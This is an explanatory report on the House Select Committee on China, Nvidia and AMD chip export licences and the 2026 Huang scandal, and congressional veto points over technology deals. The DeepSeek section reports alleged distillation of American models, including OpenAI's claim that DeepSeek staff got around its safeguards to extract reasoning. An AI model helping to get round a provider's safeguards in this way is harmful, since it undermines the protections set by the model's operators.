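Since January 2023 the House of Representatives has had a Select Committee that works only on competition with China. The senators who fought the ZTE deal in 2018, by contrast, came together over one company and lost once the defence bill was settled. The committee cannot stop a president from sharing technology, but it makes it more likely that someone will notice and object.

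### Creation and powers

The House created the committee on 10 January 2023, a week into a new Republican majority, by 365 votes to 65. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, January 10th, 2023* (2023) records that no Republican voted against it and that Democrats voted 146 to 65 in favour. Judy Chu, who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (CAPAC), voted against the committee. She said in a statement that xenophobic rhetoric could intensify anti-Asian hate and that existing committees could do the work (CAPAC, 2023).

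The committee was largely the idea of its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and former Marine intelligence officer. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was the first ranking member, the minority party's senior member on the committee. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over as chairman when Gallagher left Congress in April 2024, and the Office of the Speaker of the House (2025) announced that he would stay on for the next two years. In January 2026 the Democrats replaced Krishnamoorthi with Ro Khanna, a California progressive who had opposed forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026).

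The founding resolution, the US House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), lets the committee investigate and recommend policy but gives it no authority over bills, so it cannot amend them or send them to the House floor. It can compel evidence, and the House Select Committee on China's *Committee Rules* for 2025 and 2026 let the chair issue subpoenas without a vote or the other party's consent. Committee reports need a majority vote, and members who disagree can attach their own views.

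### Influence without legislation

Most of the committee's influence comes from publicity. It writes to a company such as Apple or BlackRock and releases the letter, holds a livestreamed hearing, and publishes a report with recommendations. Another committee may then take up a bill that Select Committee members helped write, as happened with the 2024 law on TikTok.

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi usually acted together and aimed their hearings at China's conduct rather than the Biden administration's, because recommendations with support from both parties are more likely to advance. Still, some Democrats nearly revolted over a recommendation to end China's normal trade status, and Andy Kim of New Jersey cast the only vote against a set of proposals for arming Taiwan.

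ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) reports that the Biden White House and State Department often designed China policies with the committee in mind. If so, part of the committee's effect was to make officials soften proposals or not make them at all. The committee also put companies, long the strongest lobby for stable relations with Beijing, on the defensive. One business representative compared facing the committee's inquiries to falling under the "eye of Sauron".

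The committee draws on public hostility toward China that predates it. By May 2024, surveys had found for five years running that more than three quarters of Americans viewed China unfavourably, and the first three of those years came before the committee existed.

### DeepSeek and the copying of American models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. The committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that April, with four main findings:

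- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
- It covertly changes its answers to suit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek built its model by unlawfully distilling American ones.
- The model appears to run on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands that need a licence for export to China.

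To distil a model, a developer asks it a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The developer gains some of the original's abilities without obtaining its weights. No leader has agreed to share anything when this happens, but distillation lets opponents of pooling AI development argue that China is already taking what a joint project would give it.

Much of the evidence for distillation came from DeepSeek's American competitors. According to CyberScoop, industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts for American models, and OpenAI wrote that the staff had got around its safeguards to extract the model's reasoning. OpenAI's evidence deserves weight because the company could see activity on its own service, but OpenAI also gains if Washington restricts a cheaper rival. The word "unlawful" is also open to dispute,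 since breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime.

The two parties announced the report differently. The Republican press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. The Democratic version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely".

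In February 2026 OpenAI told the committee that its efforts to block distillation had not stopped it, and Moolenaar described China's method as "steal, copy, and kill" (Taipei Times, 2026). On 16 April the committee held a hearing and released a second investigation, which found that China was extracting capabilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud" (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). The investigation also endorsed four bills on chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing.

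The committee also works through others, as with a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, with Moolenaar as an original cosponsor. The bill would set up a process to identify foreigners who extract key technical features of closed American models and punish them with measures including sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after meeting on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS.

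The Select Committee had spent a year publicizing the problem, and its chairman put his name to the bill. But its second investigation came out a day after Huizenga introduced the bill, so those published findings cannot have prompted it. The White House was also moving against distillation. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo on the practice in the week of the vote. China called the accusations groundless. American AI companies also wanted protection, and almost no voter would object. The Select Committee probably sped up the vote, but a bill this easy to support might well have passed the Foreign Affairs Committee without the Select Committee's help.

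### Investors and universities

American investors can help a Chinese AI company with money, advice and contacts. In February 2024 the committee reported that five American venture capital firms had invested about $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, including $1.9 billion in AI companies. It said some of those companies supported China's military or its surveillance of Uyghurs.

President Biden had already restricted American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology by an order in August 2023, a few weeks after the committee first wrote to some of the firms. ChinaFile lists investment restrictions among the policies that his officials shaped with the committee in mind. But senators had proposed screening such investments in 2021, and the administration was working on its order before the committee existed. The committee's pressure therefore does not explain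 why Biden introduced the rules, though it may have affected how strict they were.

In September 2024 the committee's Republicans and the House education committee counted about 8,800 papers on which researchers with Pentagon funding had worked with colleagues in China, many of whom had ties to Chinese defence research. The count is weak evidence of harm, since anyone can read a published paper. The Bucy report raised a stronger concern about what partners learn through prolonged contact.

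The investigation helped end one partnership. Georgia Tech ran an institute in Shenzhen with Tianjin University, which the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in 2020. The partnership had continued for more than three years after the listing when the committee questioned it in May 2024. That September, Georgia Tech said it would withdraw because Tianjin was still on the list.

### The science and technology agreement

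Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979, when Washington wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. It covers joint work between government agencies in fields from farming to nuclear fusion. The Senate has never had to approve it because it is not a treaty.

The Clean Energy Research Center, set up under the agreement in 2009, came fairly close to joint development of a technology. It ran for ten years and involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, companies and national laboratories. Officials in both countries praised it, but some American firms complained that it ignored the risk of sharing foundational intellectual property and gave China an advantage in electric vehicles. *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) also cites a 2017 finding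 by US patent officials that China had commercialized over 400 patents tied to projects under the agreement without any commercial benefit to the United States.

The agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023. Two months earlier, Gallagher and nine other House Republicans, including Moolenaar, urged the State Department in a letter to let it lapse (Office of Rep. Elise Stefanik, 2023). They argued that China uses civilian research for military purposes. One example they gave was a joint weather project with instrumented balloons, planned in 2018, a few years before a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. They called the technology "similar" but gave no evidence that the project had helped China build the later balloon. No Democrat signed, so the letter represented the chairman and his Republican colleagues, not the whole committee.

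The State Department extended the agreement for six months, then for another six, and let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December the two governments renewed it for five years in a much narrower form. The new version covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, as ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* reports. It also adds protections for researchers' safety and stronger terms on sharing data.

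AI would very likely have been left out of the agreement even without the letter. The Biden administration was banning exports of advanced chips to China and would hardly have set up joint AI research at the same time. The first Trump administration had already amended the agreement in 2018 over intellectual property. DefenseScoop's *Urged by House Republicans, the Pentagon and other agencies are assessing whether* (2023) reported two weeks after the letter that federal agencies were weighing whether to renew, but they had to consider that anyway because the agreement was about to expire. The Republicans probably did make it harder to renew the old text quietly.

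They also failed to get what they had asked for. Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed* that Biden's officials signed the renewal after the 2024 election, when neither he nor his party faced voters soon, and that the changes did not win over Republican opponents. The government published the text in April 2025 to little notice, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist at Villanova University, expected fewer joint programmes but thought the agreement's narrow scope would help it survive a more difficult relationship.

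### Whether the committee does more good than harm

Defenders of the committee can point to real leaks through distillation and chip smuggling, neither of which fits neatly within the work of one ordinary committee. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, and Michael Wessel, a consultant, argue that other committees see only the part of China policy under their jurisdiction, while this one can consider trade, finance and technology together. They also credit it with investigations that both parties supported.

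Critics reply that the United States misses out on scientific knowledge when it treats cooperation mainly as a source of leaks. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) argues that China probably gained more from the agreement in the past, but that Americans now have more to learn because China leads in several fields. Americans write more scientific papers with Chinese colleagues than with German, Japanese or British ones. The critics' argument is strongest for open research where both sides share their data. China has not always shared its data, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

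Another objection is that the committee's work casts suspicion on Chinese-American researchers. A Justice Department programme against Chinese spying, begun under Trump, discouraged cooperation at universities. The government ended it in 2022 after several failed prosecutions and complaints of racial profiling. The committee, which was created later, cannot prosecute anyone, but a public inquiry can damage a researcher's career without a trial. Even Doshi and Wessel want the committee to change its name and rhetoric to avoid anti-Asian racism.

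The committee has also overstated some findings, including in its Republican press release on DeepSeek. Its hearings are more balanced than its headlines. At the April 2026 hearing, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). A rival that is not racing to build such a system may have less reason to refuse to cooperate on limiting it.

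### After the November 2026 elections

The select committee is not permanent, and the Democrats, who won the House in November 2026, will decide in January whether to renew it. In a committee statement on 9 November, Moolenaar asked them to renew it, citing the competition over AI (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, who is likely to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to move the select committee's work into that committee, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

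Moving the work to Meeks's committee could help a president who wanted an AI agreement with China. Meeks defended the science agreement in 2024, although he wanted Congress to oversee its projects. In September 2026 he helped lead a group of Democrats calling for AI diplomacy with Beijing (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026)). Doshi and Wessel would keep the separate committee but have it look for realistic ways to cooperate on AI, climate change and global health. They say many Democratic foreign policy groups now favour keeping it, including some that opposed its creation.

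A Democratic committee might still scrutinize a deal that Trump made. Before he met Xi in May 2026, the committee's Democrats complained in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) that he had neither consulted Congress nor disclosed what he might give up. If the House renews the committee under its current rules, its new chair will be able to subpoena witnesses about such a deal without Republican votes.

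## Nvidia chip sales to China, 2025–2026

President Trump was letting American companies sell China some of the chips it wanted while the Select Committee was warning that China was copying and smuggling American AI technology. Members of both parties tried to limit the sales by law but had not succeeded by November 2026, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A month later Congress was close to passing new restrictions, although Trump had not been the main target of the anger.

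### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia redesigned some products to stay within the limits. One was the H20, which TechRepublic's *China Investigates NVIDIA’s H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* describes as meeting the tighter rules while remaining useful for advanced computing. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence for them. It agreed to allow the sales in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

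The government does not normally take a share of the revenue from exports it licenses. The payment gave it a financial interest in sales it was supposed to screen, and critics could accuse Trump of trading national security for money.

On 4 December 2025 senators from both parties proposed a bill that would have barred Trump for at least 30 months from licensing any chip more powerful than those China could already buy, according to Bloomberg's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). Four days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China.

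The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration set up the 25% charge as a tariff, due when the chips passed through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule ended the presumption that H200 licence applications would be refused. Officials would instead review them case by case if the exporter met extra security requirements.

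### Approvals and shipments

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed how many chips the government had approved by publishing records from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Export law usually keeps licence applications confidential but lets Congress disclose them when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Mast, a Florida Republican, belongs to the same party as the president.

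They cover H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell | 3,444,160 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
| Approved for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD | 272,000 of those |
| Shipped by 11 May | None: BIS had marked the licences "approved, not shipped" |
| Shipped by July | "Very few", a Commerce official told the committee |

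Many headlines gave the number of chips approved for sale, and some critics treated it as the number China had received. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) notes that the number that reached China is unclear. Nvidia shipped some H200s and then stopped. In November it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly chip sales in China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) attributes these sales to H200s and related chips, while Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) attributes them to less advanced ones. Even if all the sales were H200s, at an assumed price of $25,000 each they would total 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved. Sales fell short of approvals partly because Beijing limited its companies' purchases.

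The four companies in the table, which account for 31% of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of firms that it says work with China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". But the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so officials could not have found them on it at the time.

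Nvidia also named two firms in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called smuggling fronts. The *New York Times* had found their offices empty. Yet Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Mast said it would be alarming if BIS had approved sales through the two firms, but he did not say that it had.

Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the licences came with strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought approving about one chip in four showed officials were not simply granting whatever companies requested. That is a reasonable inference, but an applicant that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs. Nvidia had applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s in one application alone, and BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

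### Keeping China dependent or denying it computing power

Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to keep relying on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers who have written programs for Nvidia's software have to rework them to use chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. While they stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its products, and Nvidia earns more to spend on research. Washington also keeps the power to cut China off. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*, an article on the 2025 limits, warned that they would probably weaken American chipmakers abroad and strengthen Chinese ones.

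Opponents answer that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. A company with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and China's army can use the results. Opponents therefore argue that any sale narrows the American lead, and that China will depend on American chips only until its own factories catch up. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

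The case for withholding American chips from China is strongest while Chinese factories cannot make enough to replace them, and the case for selling improves as Chinese production grows. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and domestic factories can make only 600,000. Selling them 400,000 American chips would raise China's total to a million without taking sales from Huawei, which would already be selling all it could make. If the factories could make a million, the same sale would add no chips and would take 400,000 orders away from Chinese suppliers.

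A better American chip adds to China's computing power even when it replaces a Chinese one. Dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off supply, and Beijing had already learned from the ZTE ban to prepare for that.

### How the five bills work

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other "countries of concern". The rule could have worked almost like a ban when chips were scarce, because American buyers might have taken them all, but it would have blocked very little in a glut. The Senate passed the measure as part of its defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December.

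The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, such as the H200. The administration already forbids Blackwell sales, so the ban would change little at first, but Trump could no longer offer Xi Jinping those chips in a trade deal on his own authority.

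The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and Senator Tom Cotton's version would make exporters tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. One proposed way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer.

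Location checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was now in China, but not whether a Chinese company was using a chip still in Malaysia. An industry group whose members include Nvidia and Google argued that even "creating the impression" of American control over exported technology was harmful. There is some evidence for that worry. Semafor's *China probes Nvidia citing AI chip security risks* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when they summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20.

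The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron supply some of the most important ones, and neither is fully bound by American policy. The bill would require the Commerce and State Departments to negotiate with allied governments and give them 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to the allies' companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill with colleagues from both parties.

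The Dutch government objected to the bill on ASML's behalf. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so much of the harm would fall on an ally, as it did on Britain under the McMahon Act. Negotiators later softened the bill to require American permission for ASML to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning such servicing outright.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict the remote rental of computing power, which export controls have traditionally not covered because no chips cross a border. Even a perfect tracking system would not detect these rentals, because the chips stay where their owner said they would be.

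### Into the defence bill before the scandal

Support for tighter limits was broad well before November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March. At the end of May, the Commerce Department said its licence requirement also covered the overseas units of companies headquartered in China (Arise TV's *US Moves To Block Chinese Firms From Accessing Advanced Nvidia Chips*).

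Three of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, entered the Senate's defence bill in July. On 15 July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced the inclusion of the first, and within two days Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported on all three. Republicans had agreed to put them in the manager's amendment, a large package of changes that the bill's leaders offer together. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, but the AI Overwatch Act came to include language on rented computing.

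The defence bill then stalled until after the elections. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies used the delay to ask the administration to remove or weaken the chip measures. Most of the large AI companies' trade groups also lobbied against the measures, though the AI developer Anthropic did not.

Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September to attack Trump. Chuck Schumer called him the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", although Biden had also let Nvidia sell chips to China. The White House replied that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Nvidia played down the sales, Roll Call reported, saying that H200s in China had brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter.

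None of this made the measures likely to become law. GAIN AI had got further by the same point in 2025, having passed the full Senate, but was still dropped in the final negotiations.

### The scandal of November 2026

Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese spy, became public in early November. She is a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Jensen Huang and Beijing both reject the suspicion that she is a Chinese agent, and he says the US government never warned him about her.

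The relationship mattered politically because Huang ran a company that sold to Megaspeed and had Trump's ear on export policy. His resignation on 12 November lasted about two weeks. Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips. The Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms.

The administration also acted on rented computing. On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, Commerce issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, praised it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). BIS said that the Treasury and the White House National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS normally writes export rules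 itself, so the statement suggests the White House no longer trusted Lutnick's department to handle the problem alone.

The rule does much of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do. But Commerce can withdraw the rule, so the bill's supporters still have reason to want a law.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee for three hours. He apologized for his conduct and acknowledged he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He added that the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells to companies that assemble the computers. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about how he had put security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that", not about his private life (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking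 Committee*).

During the hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on with his work if it found nothing important. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) also reports that Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. Senators have voted to subpoena him if he does not appear.

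### What the scandal added

The chip measures needed the consent of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee. He gave it on the day of Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and the defence bill's final text could appear within days.

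The timing suggests that the scandal influenced Scott, though he might have agreed anyway, since the measures had been in the Senate package since July. He was not the only Republican to become more enthusiastic. A week into the scandal, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers credited the scandal with improving the bills' chances. They had an interest in saying so, because a bill that looks certain to pass attracts votes.

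The scandal also weakened the opposition. Nvidia had helped defeat GAIN AI in 2025, and at the hearing Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to do so. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he asked. Huang was apologizing to senators and was in no position to lobby them. Nvidia also had less to lose by then, because it had stopped selling H200s in China and had told investors to expect no revenue there. Three days before the hearing, it said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips.

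Support for the chip measures therefore predated the scandal, but the scandal probably made them much harder to trade away. Negotiators had dropped the ZTE ban in 2018, when few voters were paying attention. To drop the chip measures in December 2026, they would have to act two weeks before Lutnick was due to explain himself in public.

Trump could still block the new limits. His White House opposed GAIN AI, and on 3 December lawmakers were still seeking his approval. His November rule on rented computing shows that he accepts part of what they want. He has used chip exports in dealings with Beijing, so he would probably object most to the parts that take away his discretion.

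### Who has been punished

Nvidia has faced the most visible consequences. It is under federal investigation and faces demands for its internal records, and its chief executive lost his job for about two weeks. Investors reacted less strongly. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% on the day the committee released the licence records, but the Nasdaq index fell 2.2% that day and AMD, which had no part in the scandal, fell 7.7%, so most of Nvidia's drop may have been unrelated to the records.

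The policy of selling to China has also weakened. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales remains in force, but Nvidia has stopped using the licences, the administration has closed one route to chips through rented computing, and Congress may soon be able to review each new licence.

Lutnick is the official most at risk because his department issued the licences. Despite talk in the White House of pushing him out, he still had his job when Huang testified.

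It is too early to say whether Trump himself will suffer politically. Republicans have mostly been able to attack Nvidia without attacking him. In his opening statement at the hearing, Scott condemned companies that put profit ahead of national security but did not mention Trump, who had authorized the H200 sales and vouched for Huang. Some Republicans have been less careful. Cotton, who also fought Trump over ZTE, said he would pursue the investigation even if it implicated the president, according to a headline on Political Wire. Democrats will control the House committees from January and have more reason than Scott to ask about Trump's role.

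The sales themselves had drawn criticism and several bills for more than a year, but no one had lost a job over them. The records that caused alarm in November were dated 11 May, and a Commerce official had discussed the shipments with the committee in July. The approvals attracted far more attention once the story included a suspected spy, so a leader who judged the danger from the early reaction would have badly underestimated it.

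China obtained few H200s. Its companies also got American computing power by renting chips abroad and, by Huang's account, through smuggling, neither of which Trump had agreed to. If the defence bill passes as planned, China will lose access its companies had found for themselves, as well as the chance to bargain with Trump for Blackwell chips.

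## How Congress can block an agreement to share technology

A president who makes a deal with a rival government still has to get it accepted at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares this to playing at two tables at once, one with foreign negotiators and the other with legislators, agencies and interest groups. Putnam called the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

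A veto point is a stage at which some person or body can stop a policy from taking effect. Each veto point can shrink the win-set, and so can requiring a larger majority. Suppose a technology deal can fall anywhere from 0, where the United States shares nothing, to 100, where it shares everything. China will not sign a deal below 40. The president would accept up to 70, a bare majority of senators up to 55, and two-thirds of senators up to 45.

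A president who can act alone can agree to anything from 40 to 70. Needing a Senate majority narrows that range to 40 to 55, and needing two-thirds narrows it to 40 to 45. If a committee chair who would accept at most 35 can also block the deal, no agreement is possible, because 35 is below the minimum of 40.

A government can benefit when few deals would win approval at home, because any deal that survives will be close to the least the other side would accept. President Carter's negotiators used this argument when they warned Panama that a canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But the same constraint makes a government's promises less believable, because a leader may mean to keep a promise and still fail to get it approved at home, which Putnam called "involuntary defection." Beijing would have to consider the Senate as well as the president before showing American researchers its best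 work.

### Treaties, statutes and executive agreements

The president's choice of legal route determines how many votes a deal needs. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. Congress can instead approve an agreement through an ordinary statute, which takes a majority in each house (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). In practice, most statutes also need 60 senators to end debate if opponents try to prolong it.

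Most agreements take neither route. The United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989, according to Bradley's *Introductory Note to Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act*. Most executive agreements rest on powers that Congress has already given the president by statute. An agreement that rests on the president's constitutional powers alone can promise only what the president can carry out with those powers, as Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) notes. Presidents also make non-binding deals, which don't change existing law.

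Neither kind of deal lets a president ignore an export ban. The licensing authority that Congress has delegated to the executive branch is more useful for sharing technology.

Congress has focused on learning about executive agreements rather than restricting them. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send congressional leaders the text and legal basis of new agreements every month and publish most of the agreements within 120 days. These requirements also cover non-binding deals that could significantly affect foreign policy, but not those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. A president who wanted to avoid disclosing a non-binding AI deal would therefore have a reason to make it under the Defense Department's authority.

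Congress can also override an agreement later. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains that a new statute can displace an earlier agreement inside the United States, although the country would then be violating international law.

### What *Chadha* changed

Congress used to be able to stop a president more easily, through the legislative veto. It would delegate a power but let one or both houses cancel particular uses of it by a simple vote, without the president's signature. The Jackson–Vanik amendment on Soviet trade contained such a veto. Justice Lewis Powell (1983), in his opinion in *INS v. Chadha*, noted that Congress had put legislative vetoes into "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s.

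The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House cancelled that decision in 1975 without debate or a recorded vote. The Court's majority held that the House had in effect legislated, which requires both houses to pass a measure and present it to the president. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each house.

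The 1981 sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia shows how much difference this made. Under the old rules, President Reagan needed to win a majority in one house. The House voted against the sale 301 to 111, but he won the Senate 52 to 48 after making written commitments about how the sale would work.

In February 1986, Congress amended the arms export law to comply with *Chadha*, which meant the president could veto a resolution blocking a sale. That May, the Senate voted 73 to 22, and the House 356 to 62, to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Five years earlier, those votes would have ended the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the most controversial missiles from the sale. He kept the rest because the Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him was one vote short of the required two-thirds.

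### Reviews of nuclear agreements and arms sales

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with another country before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel there. The president consults the foreign affairs committees for 30 days and then submits the agreement to Congress for another 60. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that an agreement that meets the law's standard terms, such as a guarantee against military use, can then take effect unless Congress enacts a law against it. If the president has exempted the agreement from any of those terms, it cannot take effect unless Congress enacts a law approving it.

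For major arms sales, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice, or 15 for close allies. Congress can then pass a resolution of disapproval, which senators cannot filibuster because the law limits debate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), Congress has never blocked a sale this way. One resolution became law, in 1985, but it only led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as the Trump administration did for sales to four Middle Eastern countries in March 2026.

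The committees have more influence before Congress is formally notified of a sale. The State Department shows them major sales in advance and generally waits if a member places a hold. A single member can therefore delay a sale that Congress could forbid only with a two-thirds vote. However, the law does not require the department to wait, so the administration can proceed despite a hold.

### The vote arithmetic

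The table assumes that every member votes and that the president vetoes any attempt to stop the deal:

| Route | What the president needs | Votes needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 34 senators |
| Agreement approved by an ordinary statute | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 41 senators or 218 representatives |
| Standard section 123 agreement or major arms sale | No vote | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
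| Executive agreement or export licence | No vote | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Project that needs new public money | A spending law | 41 senators or 218 representatives |

Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, or save an executive agreement by refusing to override a veto. Suppose 55 senators oppose a deal and 45 support it. Even with the same terms and public opinion, the deal would fail as a treaty, 22 votes short of the 67 it needs, but survive as an executive agreement because its opponents would be 12 votes short of an override.

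The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes successful veto overrides as "exceedingly rare", so a president can usually stop a stand-alone bill banning a deal that needs no vote. A ban is harder to veto if Congress attaches it to the annual defence bill or to the law that funds the government, because the president can veto only a whole bill and must accept the ban or reject everything else as well.

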